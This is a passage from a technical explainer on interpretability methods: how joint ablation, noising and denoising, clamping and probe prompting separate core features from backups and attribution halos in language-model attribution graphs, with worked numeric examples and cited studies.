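Their interventions were stricter in some respects than those in *Circuit Tracing*. Only the MLP layer containing the altered feature used a transcoder, and the rest of the model ran normally, including many layers that the graphs do not cover. The researchers judged the effect on the finished image, and in ten experiments the people labelling the images did not know which ones came from an intervention. One experiment examined the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With equally large interventions, changing features chosen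 from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. In this experiment, the graph's edges provided information about what to change that a list of active features did not.

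## Separating core nodes from redundant ones

An investigator has to remove nodes together as well as one at a time. If removing a single node does little apparent damage, the node may be irrelevant or may have a backup. Removing nodes one at a time cannot show which, however carefully the investigator chooses the replacement value and the measure of damage.

### What joint removal adds

Suppose that the correct answer's logit exceeds that of its nearest competitor by 10, and that two nodes, A and B, both have edges to the answer. This invented table gives the drop in the margin when an investigator removes A, B or both, for four ways in which the model might work:

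| Structure | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B back each other up | 1 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| A and B add up | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| A and B are both needed | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| A does the work, B is idle | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The last column is

interaction = joint drop − (drop for A alone + drop for B alone)

For the backups, the interaction is 8 − (1 + 1) = 6. A positive interaction means each node partly compensates for the loss of the other. A negative one means the two removals destroy the same thing, so the second adds little damage. An interaction of zero means the separate drops add up to the joint drop, even if one of them is zero.

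An investigator who removed only B would see a drop of 1 in the first case and 0 in the last, and might discard B in both. But once A is gone, removing B causes a further drop of 7 in the first case and none in the last. Removing a node on its own may therefore not distinguish a backup from an idle node, so the investigator has to remove its partner first.

The pattern 8, 8, 8 has two possible causes. A and B may be successive steps, like "Dallas" and "Texas", or they may be separate inputs to a later feature that needs both. To find out which, the investigator can remove A and measure B's activation. B becomes much weaker if the two are successive steps and stays about the same if they are separate inputs.

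The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that nodes A and B each contribute 2 logits to a 4-logit margin between two possible answers. Ablating A, B and both lowers the margin by 2, 2 and 4 logits, so the interaction is zero. But the probability of the right answer falls from 98% to 88% when one node is ablated and to 50% when both are. These drops of 10, 10 and 48 percentage points give an interaction of +28, so two nodes whose effects simply add look like backups. The KL divergence exaggerates the effect even more, with values of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.60, so the logit difference is the safer measure for this test.

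A large drop after ablating a single node can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines autoencoder features that jointly reconstruct the direction in which a model's activations vary most. These features make up about 1% of those in use, but their share of the total damage from single ablations is 2 to 66 times what their number would predict. They also rarely reappear in a retrained autoencoder. In four models, removing only the part of each feature's output that lies outside the shared direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage. This suggests that the ablations upset a balance between features that normally cancel each other out.

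Removing two features together can show that they cancel each other out. Suppose the measure is a loss, which can rise whichever way the output moves. Removing either feature alone might raise the loss by 8, while removing both leaves it unchanged. The interaction is then 0 − 8 − 8 = −16, and neither feature is core, because the model does equally well without the pair.

### Backups, sums and joint requirements as logic gates

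*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three structures in the table as logic gates. A gate consists of a receiving node and the edges leading into it. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all the edges are intact, as when A and B are both needed. In an OR gate, any one edge is enough, as with backups. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own share. Idle edges don't belong to any gate.

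Testing each edge in two directions identifies the gates without the need to test pairs of edges. Noising starts from the original prompt and replaces one edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one edge's original value.

| Gate | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
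| AND | The receiver loses its effect | No change, because the other input is still missing |
| OR | No change, because the other input is enough | The receiver regains its effect |
| ADDER | The effect shrinks | Part of the effect returns |

An edge that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect belongs to an ADDER gate.

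How much of a gate noising or denoising recovers depends on the search method. A greedy search such as ACDC finds all AND and ADDER edges by noising, but keeps only one edge of each OR gate. When denoising, it keeps only one edge of each AND gate. If it restores the first input of an AND gate, the output doesn't change, so it marks that input as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then completes the gate and changes the output, so the search keeps only the second. Gradient methods do worse because they score every edge with the others at their starting values. They miss OR gates completely when noising and AND gates completely when denoising.

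To check the classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more, and for OR gates, removing a single edge did little. The single-edge results are weak evidence, because the edges had been sorted using a similar test. The comparison between one and two edges is more informative, though they measured damage by KL divergence, which tends to make the second removal look worse than it is.

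The method requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these look like AND edges. The number of gates of each type also varies with the search method. A greedy search finds roughly equal numbers of all three types, while a method that learns a mask over the edges finds far more ADDER edges, so neither count reliably measures the model's redundancy.

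Redundancy can also make repeated searches disagree. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. At 1,000 edges, ACDC circuits found by noising alone differed by about 22 more edges on average than those found by both methods. For the mask-learning method, the gap was about 90 edges. If an edge appears in only some searches, the investigator should look for a substitute.

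The researchers compared the gates with the known functions of GPT-2's heads and found that OR gates almost always combined inputs from heads with the same function, while AND gates typically combined inputs from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable parts, and it suggests that features with similar labels are the ones to test first as possible backups.

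In an attribution graph, noising a feature means setting it to its value from a matched prompt, and denoising it means copying its original value into the run on that prompt. This takes two runs per feature, far fewer than testing all pairs. But the result doesn't identify the feature's partner if an OR gate has many inputs, and it can miss a dormant backup, which does nothing in the original run, so copying its value into another run restores nothing.

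### Self-repair in attention heads and layers

The best-known evidence for backups comes from experiments on whole heads and layers between 2022 and 2024. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small by removing the original three and checking which heads then wrote the name more strongly. This case resembles the first row of the table, but with two groups of heads instead of two nodes.

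McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers and named it the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. When they removed a single attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, another attention layer often contributed more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, so the backups did not arise from random units being switched off during training. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, and do so less after an ablation.

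In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models, using ordinary text like the models' training data rather than a single task. Later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, but usually not all. The amount recovered varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

Some of this repair came from the last normalisation step before the logits rather than from backups. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by about 11%. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and did so less after the head was removed.

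An unexpectedly small drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a second node carries the same information, because the model may have amplified the remaining signal or stopped suppressing the answer. The older experiments also don't show how common self-repair is among transcoder features, which are much smaller units than heads or layers.

### Freezing later components

To measure compensation, an investigator can remove a node twice. In the first run, the rest of the model responds freely, and the drop is the node's total effect. In the second, the investigator holds the components that might compensate at their values from the intact run. Then

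compensation = drop with those components frozen − drop with them free

If removing A lowers the margin by 1 when everything can respond and by 5 when a later feature B is frozen, B's response compensated for 4. Freezing the candidates one at a time shows which ones compensate. The investigator can also freeze the normalisation divisor separately to measure how much of the compensation is just rescaling.

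In an experiment on GPT-2 small by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, compensation hid almost nine tenths of the name movers' effect, so they ranked below their own backups in the free run.

Freezing every later component is usually a mistake, because it also blocks the normal route by which an early feature acts. Suppose A adds 1 directly to the margin and 3 through "say Austin", and a backup makes up for 3 when A is ablated. Ablating A with nothing frozen lowers the margin by 1. Freezing everything after A also gives a drop of 1, because neither "say Austin" nor the backup can respond, so comparing the two drops doesn't reveal the compensation. Freezing only the backup gives the correct drop of 4.

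Even selective freezing doesn't detect every backup. If two features are active and either one alone provides enough input to a later feature, removing one may not change the other. In that case, freezing the other at its original value makes no difference, and the investigator has to remove both to detect the backup.

Published tests of attribution graphs often freeze more of the model than is ideal for separating core nodes from redundant ones. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, fix attention patterns during their interventions, so a backup that depends on a head attending somewhere new cannot take over. A feature that looks core in such a test could be redundant when the rest of the model can change in response to the ablation.

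### Evidence from sparse features

A more recent experiment tested features instead of heads. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million autoencoder features from six models. They focused on features that respond to one word and its variants, because it is clear which output these should affect, and reported ablation results for about 26,600 of them. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the model continue, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's word. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength.

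Removing single-token features lowered the corresponding word's logit more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder, but the effect was often small. For features of content nouns, about half of the sample, the average drop was 0.06, and only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. For features of numbers, the average drop was 0.52, and 58% changed it by more than 0.1. A typical feature may therefore not be a core node even when the average effect is statistically significant.

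The researchers also counted a feature as "recovered" if the word's rank, read directly from the residual stream at the layer of the ablation, stayed within twice its original value. In the two models with LlamaScope autoencoders, 96 to 98% of features met this criterion. With GemmaScope autoencoders, 62 to 71% met it on the Gemma-2 models and 91% on Gemma-3-1B.

"Recovery" is a misleading name because the measurement is taken before any later layer can respond to the removal, so it can't show that the model repaired the damage. It shows only that enough information about the word remained in the stream without the feature. Another feature may have been acting as a backup, or the removed feature may have contributed almost nothing. Distinguishing these cases would require removing features jointly.

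A feature can still matter when recovery is high. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature lowered the final logit of its word in 88% of cases, even though the word's rank at the same layer hardly changed. Cho and colleagues interpret the high recovery as local redundancy, but rank is a coarse measure, since a word's lead over other words can shrink without changing its rank.

Whether a feature looks redundant can also depend on the autoencoder. On Gemma-3-1B, recovery was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with another set of autoencoders that uses a different rule for choosing active features. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were much closer, at 71% and 68%. The difference between the Llama and Gemma results is harder to interpret because both the model and the autoencoder changed. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablation checks after switching to a different family of autoencoders, which seems sensible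 for transcoders too.

Removing early features disrupted the following layers much more than removing late features, which mostly changed the output directly. On the Gemma models in this comparison, early ablations did 4 to 16 times as much total damage to later readings of the word as late ones. For an early feature, an investigator should therefore record the effects on later features as well as on the final logit.

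### Testing many nodes

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. This table counts the removals for three sets of candidates, starting with the 55-node graph from *Circuit Tracing*:

| Candidates | Singles | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 1,485 | 26,235 |
| 255 | 255 | 32,385 | 2.7 million |
| 4,188 | 4,188 | 8.8 million | 12.2 billion |

At ten runs per second, the pairs for the largest set would take about ten days and the triples almost 39 years.

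The two larger sets come from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026), which used cross-layer transcoders. In Llama-3.2-1B, an average prompt activated 4,188 features, counting a feature once for each position where it was active, but only about 255 had a measurable effect when the researchers altered them one at a time. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 5,190 and 185.

Testing only pairs among the 255 features would leave out every backup that has no effect when removed alone. Chen, He and Mesgarani attribute the many zeros to redundancy and compensation, but single removals cannot show how many of the zero-effect features are backups and how many are idle.

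The search takes fewer runs if it starts with a few "anchor" features that have a high influence in the graph but a small effect when removed, which suggests that other features compensate for them. The investigator keeps one anchor removed while removing each of the other features in turn. A feature is a possible backup if removing it causes a much larger drop than it did with the anchor in place. With ten anchors and 4,188 features, this takes about 42,000 runs, or just over an hour at ten per second. If an anchor has several backups, removing only one of them may still have no effect. The investigator then has to remove whole groups of features with similar labels, or remove each backup found along with the anchor and repeat the search.

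In **greedy removal**, the investigator removes the least damaging node, measures all the remaining nodes again, and repeats this until the behaviour fails. Like ACDC, this keeps only one of two backups, so it helps to run the procedure in several random orders. A node that remains every time is probably core, one that never remains is probably idle, and one that remains only sometimes probably has a substitute. Measuring every remaining node at each step takes up to 1,540 runs for 55 nodes. Testing each node once in a random order takes only 55 runs, so 20 orders take 1,100.

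**Keep-only tests.** The investigator can also ablate everything except a chosen set of edges and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Chen and colleagues show that a set passes if it contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates and one edge from each OR gate. To do the most damage when removed, a set needs every OR edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A set can therefore pass the keep-only test even though the model works almost as well without it, which matters when judging whether a circuit is complete.

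A small set of features rarely preserves everything. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Chen, He and Mesgarani recovered about 30% of Llama-3.2-1B's logit difference by keeping the 50 best features on each prompt, and 76% by keeping 800. The best 100 features reproduced the model's output distribution about as well as 4,000 random active ones. Much of the behaviour comes from a few features, but many others contribute a little, so an investigator has to decide how small a contribution must be for a feature to count as unnecessary.

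Removing random subsets of nodes, rather than chosen combinations, lets one estimate how much each node and each pair contributes. If every subset contains half the nodes, both nodes in a given pair are removed in about a quarter of the runs, so 400 runs test each pair about 100 times. But removing half the nodes usually destroys the behaviour, which makes the results uninformative. Removing a tenth disrupts the behaviour less, but both nodes in a given pair are then removed in only about four of 400 runs.

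Averages over such samples can hide the structure. One common average, the Shapley value, is the mean drop a node causes when the nodes are removed one at a time, in every possible order. For the backups in the first table, removing A causes a drop of 1 if A goes first and 7 if it goes second, an average of 4. If the effects of A and B add up, the drop is 4 in both orders. If both nodes are needed, the drop is 8 if A goes first and 0 if it goes second, again an average of 4. The Shapley value keeps the backup from looking worthless, but it gives the same score to three different structures. The investigator should report the drop in each context as well as the average.

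Pairs can also miss an interaction among three nodes. For a small group, it is feasible to test every combination. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this for a model of gene activity in cells, and the design would work just as well for a language model. He chose eight triplets of features and tested all seven removals for each, from the three singles to the whole triplet. The three-way interaction is

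interaction = triplet drop − sum of the three pair drops + sum of the three single drops

If any one of three features is enough to produce the answer, ablating one or two of them might cause a drop of 0 and ablating all three a drop of 8, which gives an interaction of 8. An investigator who tested only single features and pairs would conclude that all three were idle. Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects, whereas the backups in the table above have a joint effect larger than the sum.

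### Adding interactions to the ranking

Chen, He and Mesgarani built a cheap test of pairs into PIE, a pipeline that first selects features and only then pays for descriptions of them. It ranks the features with a form of attribution patching. Features near the cut-off can then earn a higher place if they work well with features that are safely above it. For a boundary feature b and a selected feature c, the synergy is

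synergy = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the behaviour returns when the features are restored.

This score starts from missing features instead of present ones, which reverses the signs. With the two backups, removing both lowers the margin from 10 to 2. Restoring either one raises it to 9, a recovery of 7, and restoring both recovers 8. The synergy is 8 − 7 − 7 = −6, compared with an interaction of +6 for removals. When both nodes are needed, restoring one does nothing and restoring both recovers 8, so the synergy is +8. Positive synergy therefore indicates cooperation, and negative synergy indicates redundancy.

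For each boundary feature, PIE samples eight of the selected features as partners and takes the median synergy across the pairs. It divides this by the partners' median individual effect, sets negative results to zero, and adds three times the result to the boundary feature's standardised attribution score. With 25 boundary features and 75 selected ones, for example, sampling reduces the number of pairs from 1,875 to 200.

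One feature that gained a place responds to words beginning with "J". It had a synergy of +0.156 with a later feature for given names, which suggests that the spelling helps the model recognise names. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, as expected if both carry evidence for the same word. Chen, He and Mesgarani suggest that the "Jacob" feature may be a backup that arose when the transcoder was trained, or that it may bypass the more general "J" feature. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the pair score alone.

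The new ranking helped most with very small circuits. With 50 features on the name task, it lowered the average KL divergence from the original model from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. These results are about as good as those from the ordinary ranking with 75 features. With 100 features the improvement was only about 0.01, and with 200 it disappeared.

PIE is designed to keep cooperating features, so it is a poor detector of backups. It sets negative synergy to zero, which removes the values that would reveal them. Taking the median can also hide a backup, because a backup may have only one partner, and one strong value among eight hardly affects the median. An investigator looking for redundant nodes should keep the individual pair scores and start with the most negative ones.

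### Parallel paths in the Michael Jordan graph

Two paths to the same answer in a graph are not always redundant. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the graph by Ameisen and colleagues, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and runs through features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. The other starts at the name and runs through features about basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit.

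The two paths probably both contribute to the "basketball" logit, as in the second or third row of the first table. They are unlikely to be backups for each other, because suppressing either one had a large effect on the logit, whereas a backup should have preserved the answer. They are also unlikely to be two steps of one chain, because suppressing one path had a smaller effect on the other, whereas removing the first step of a chain would have disabled the second.

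Ameisen and colleagues do not report removing both paths together, so the experiment doesn't show whether their contributions add up or each path needs the other. The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on what is measured. If the sport path raises "basketball" and "football" equally, an investigator who measured only the difference between the two would see no effect from removing the path, even though it is partly why the model names a sport at all.

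## Telling a multi-feature circuit from one feature and its attribution halo

Many attribution graphs contain a cluster of features with similar labels and high influence scores. Each feature may contribute part of the effect, or one may produce all of it while the rest form an attribution halo around it. Removing features in pairs does not always distinguish these cases. If two features repeat the same signal and the answer depends on that signal's full strength, the effects of removing them add up, just as they would if the features carried different information.

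### How a halo forms

One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. When several narrow features are active on the same prompt, each gets its own node and influence score, even if the model is using a single concept.

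Shabalin and Piotrowski found near-duplicates of this kind when they traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The pruned graph from one of their own transcoders contained several features whose strongest activations were all on the token "red". Two of these drew on almost the same neurons, were active together and both contributed to the answer. The graph from the publicly released Gemma Scope transcoders instead contained features that closely matched three individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this only weak evidence about how the model stores "red", but the number of "red" nodes clearly depended on the transcoder.

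A halo can also span layers. A model may compute a concept early and use it late, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that every per-layer dictionary can relearn a feature that persists in between. The model may also have to keep strengthening the signal, because the residual stream often grows with depth and each layer divides the stream by its size before using it. Suppose a "Copenhagen" signal has length 2 in a stream of length 10, a ratio of 0.2. If the stream grows to 40 and the signal doesn't grow, the ratio falls to 0.05. Later layers have to add 6 units in the same direction to restore the ratio, and a per-layer graph shows each addition as a separate feature.

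Ameisen and colleagues attribute the path of seven Copenhagen features to such amplification. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer 1 can make all the additions, so the path disappears from the transcoder's graph.

Other members of a halo, such as a feature that raises "Austin" and "Houston" equally, respond to the main feature without affecting the choice of answer. Such a feature may be very active, but activity is a poor guide to importance. Chen, He and Mesgarani kept 200 features per prompt in Gemma-2-2B on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Choosing the most active features gave a KL divergence from the original model of 1.18, while choosing by estimated effect gave 0.52.

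Finally, because influence ignores the signs of edges, two companions that cancel each other out can both score higher than the main feature.

### Clamping one side and ablating the other

To test whether one feature alone produces the cluster's effect, a researcher can clamp part of the cluster, holding it at its values from the intact run. To clamp a feature in the original model, the researcher measures how far its activation has moved during the altered run and adds back the difference, multiplied by the feature's decoder vector.

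The test takes two runs, one with the main feature clamped and its neighbours ablated, and one with the main feature ablated and its neighbours clamped. Without clamping, ablating the main feature would also switch off any neighbours it drives, and the result would not include their own contribution.

In an invented example, the correct answer leads its nearest competitor by 10 logits in the intact model and by 2 when the whole cluster is ablated. The 2 is the floor, because features outside the cluster supply it. The table lists four possible pairs of results:

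| Main feature clamped, neighbours ablated | Main feature ablated, neighbours clamped | Likely structure |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2.5 | One effective feature with a halo |
| 5 | 6 | A distributed circuit |
| 9.5 | 9 | Either side can support the answer alone |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Each side needs the other |

It helps to convert each score into the share of the cluster's effect that remains:

share = (score − floor) / (intact score − floor)

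A score of 9.5 means that 7.5 of the 8 logits remain, or 94%, and a score of 2.5 means that 6% remain. In the distributed case, the main feature alone preserves 38% and the neighbours alone preserve 50%. These add up to 88%, so the main feature and its neighbours mostly contribute separately. A total far above 100% suggests that they can substitute for each other, and one far below it suggests that the effect requires both. Real results will often fall between the rows, so the investigator should decide what counts as a halo before running the ablations.

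The pair 9.5 and 2.5 can mislead if a neighbour lies upstream of the main feature. Suppose the main feature is "Texas", and "Dallas" affects the answer only through it. Ablating "Dallas" changes almost nothing while "Texas" is clamped, and clamping "Dallas" does almost nothing to preserve the answer once "Texas" is ablated. "Dallas" therefore looks like part of the halo even though it is a real step in the circuit. In any chain, this test makes the last feature before the answer look like the main one, because the earlier features act through it.

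To detect such a step, the investigator ablates "Dallas" again but lets "Texas" change in response. If both "Texas" and the answer weaken, "Dallas" is driving "Texas", the main feature. But ablating an early copy of "Texas" would have the same effect, so the investigator still has to check whether the ablated feature carries different information from "Texas".

The pair 5 and 6 can also mislead in the opposite direction. If it takes all seven Copenhagen features to keep the signal strong, clamping the earliest and ablating the other six would weaken the answer, and the cluster would look like a distributed circuit. But the later features would be amplifying one concept, not adding steps. The clamping test measures only how the effect is divided, so other tests are needed to find what each part contributes.

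### Comparing the neighbours with the main feature

**Matched random sets.** The investigator should repeat the ablation on random groups that have the same number of features in each layer as the neighbours, with similar activation and influence. Suppose ablating the neighbours lowers the score from 10 to 9.5 while the main feature is clamped. If ablating the random groups lowers it by 0.3 to 0.8, the drop of 0.5 is not specific to the neighbours. If the random groups lower it by only 0.05, the neighbours probably make a small contribution of their own.

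Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a later version of the 2025 paper on automated labelling, tried to switch a model's answer from one entity to another in four subject areas. In three of these, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, though they rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the original answer is therefore weak evidence that the ablated features were involved in producing it.

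**Shared output direction.** Later layers read only the sum of what earlier ones wrote. If two features in the same layer and at the same position write in the same direction, a later layer cannot tell which of them supplied the signal. The investigator can measure this with the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors d₁ and d₂:

cosine = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

A value near 1 suggests that the features strengthen the same signal. To test this causally, the investigator keeps the part of each neighbour's output that lies along the main feature's direction and removes the rest. For example, if the main feature writes along (1, 0) and a neighbour writes (0.9, 0.2), the intervention removes only (0, 0.2). If the model's answer does not change, the neighbour's only useful contribution is to strengthen the main feature's signal. A neighbour that writes in a nearly orthogonal direction is more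 likely to carry different information.

The combined direction of a group of features can be much more stable than its membership. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built a toxicity circuit and a sycophancy circuit in Gemma-2-2B twice, from different random draws of example texts. The two versions shared 77% of their combined edges for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. But their average output directions at each layer had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Some of that agreement comes from averaging, which hides differences between individual features, so a stable average cannot replace a comparison of the separate decoder vectors.

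One test is to find inputs that activate one feature without the other. A question about Houston should activate "Texas" but not "Dallas", which would be evidence that the two features represent different things. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph respond to different cases and contexts, so changing the capital letter or the surrounding text might switch off one while leaving another active. If the acronym stays the same whichever feature is active, the differences between the features do not matter for this task.

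Two features whose activations rise and fall together on every prompt tested may still differ on others. The investigator should look for prompts on which they differ, starting with the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

If a cluster contains several real parts, a transcoder trained from a different random seed should also represent them, though perhaps with different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how much of a graph's squared norm, a measure of its total size, could be reconstructed using an autoencoder trained from a different seed. Matching features one to one reconstructed only 22% for the whole graph. Writing each feature vector as a combination of a few vectors from the other autoencoder raised this to 57%.

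The investigator should therefore look for a group in the second dictionary that writes in the same direction, rather than a counterpart for each feature. A pruned graph may also seem to lack a part that the dictionary contains. On the features that one seed selected, the combinations reconstructed 85% of the graph when the other graph kept all its features, but only 47% when it kept just its own selection. These experiments used autoencoders, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as an open question how sensitive cross-layer circuits are to choices such as training data.

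### A supernode as a claim about units

When researchers merge features into a supernode, they claim that those features act as one unit on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand when the features respond to similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or share incoming and outgoing edges. They generally want the members to excite each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but no single method produced all the groups they needed.

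Which supernode a feature belongs in depends on the prompt. For the question about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers kept it because it is active on the name and its other meaning does not matter for that question. On a prompt about business strategy, the same feature would belong in a different supernode.

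To compute the edge from a supernode S to a supernode T, they use the formula

edge(S → T) = Σₜ [xₜ × Σₛ A′ₜₛ] / Σₜ xₜ

The sums run over the features t in T and s in S. A′ₜₛ is the weight of the edge from s to t, and xₜ is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

In an invented example, T contains two "Texas" features. One gets all its input from outside, with 60% coming from the "Dallas" supernode. The other gets 80% of its input from the first "Texas" feature, 10% from "Dallas" and 10% from elsewhere, so its external fraction is 0.2. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is

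(1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.52

A plain average of 0.6 and 0.1 would give 0.35. The formula gives little weight to a feature that mostly copies another member, so adding copies to a supernode barely dilutes its incoming edges. But the simplified diagram therefore looks much the same whether the supernode contains one effective feature or ten. To distinguish these cases, the investigator has to keep the list of members with the diagram and ablate the members separately and jointly.

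### Grouping features automatically

Manual grouping is slow. An experienced researcher may need about two hours for one prompt, according to Birardi and Paulo, who developed probe prompting to automate the work. The method tests each feature on a few new prompts and groups features that behave alike:

1. Keep the features that account for 95% of the graph's summed influence.
2. Have a language model list the concepts in the original prompt and write a handful of probe prompts about them, usually four or five, with similar wording.
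3. Record where each feature is most active on every probe.
4. Assign the feature one of four roles by fixed thresholds, and name it after a word.
5. Merge features with the same role and the same name.

A dictionary feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes. A concept feature peaks on several related words, and a relationship feature is active across much of the text. A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular word. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. In the probes, it was active on "is", "the" and "as" when "capital" came next, so the method labelled it "say capital".

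On the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B's graph into eight supernodes. These scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human-labelled version of the same graph used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 and 0.30. Including more features usually raises both scores, so the higher scores do not show that the automatic groups are better.

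Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the groups by swapping entities. They left attention free to change, suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another and checked whether the model gave the second entity's answer. For 49 US states, they tried to change the answer to Austin. Swaps with the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and swaps with the human groups 38 times, too small a difference to favour either. Both kinds of swap used automatic groups for the original state, because human labels existed only for the Dallas graph.

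They then ran the test on all pairs of states and in three other subject areas. One control used random features matched by layer, and the other used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

| Subject | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
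| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages are success rates under favourable settings. For each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of the input, intermediate step and answer, and searched for a suitable strength if the default failed. They applied comparable searches to the controls, so the gap is still good evidence that the labels identify features with the right effect. It also shows that high influence alone is not enough to find them.

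A successful swap does not show that every member of a group matters. If one "Texas" feature had the whole effect and 50 others formed a halo, amplifying all 51 would still change the answer. To find out how many members matter, an investigator has to repeat the swap with fewer of them, or clamp the strongest feature and ablate the rest. Probe prompting helps choose the neighbours for that test.

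The method's thresholds come from pilot graphs, and the researchers did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds change. They tested the method on only one model, using English factual questions with an intermediate step.

### When the graph leaves out a step

An investigator who distrusts long chains of similar features may prefer a cross-layer graph, which tends to merge them. But the merging can go too far. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that computes

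(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is either 1 or −1. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew exactly how the network worked. Four neurons in its first layer detect the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

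i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1 and the output is 1. If c and d are equal instead, g is 0 and the output is 0. The second layer depends on the original inputs only through the first layer's intermediate results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final output directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

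A graph made with this transcoder would run from the inputs to the answer in one step, even though ablating the second-layer neuron in the actual network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps, and its second-layer features read only from the intermediate results.

The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1 and the other factors in the penalty multiply to 1. Two separate features with one decoder vector each have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. One feature with two decoder vectors has a combined length of √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2), or about 0.89. Once an early feature is active, having it write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there. A shortcut may need more features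 in the dictionary, but the penalty counts only those active on a given input.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma-2

To look for the same tendency in language models, the researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the numbers in the per-layer version were similar across layers. They trained all the per-layer transcoders together, so joint training alone cannot explain the difference.

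They also compared graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the most likely token built up steadily from layer to layer. With a cross-layer transcoder, almost all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

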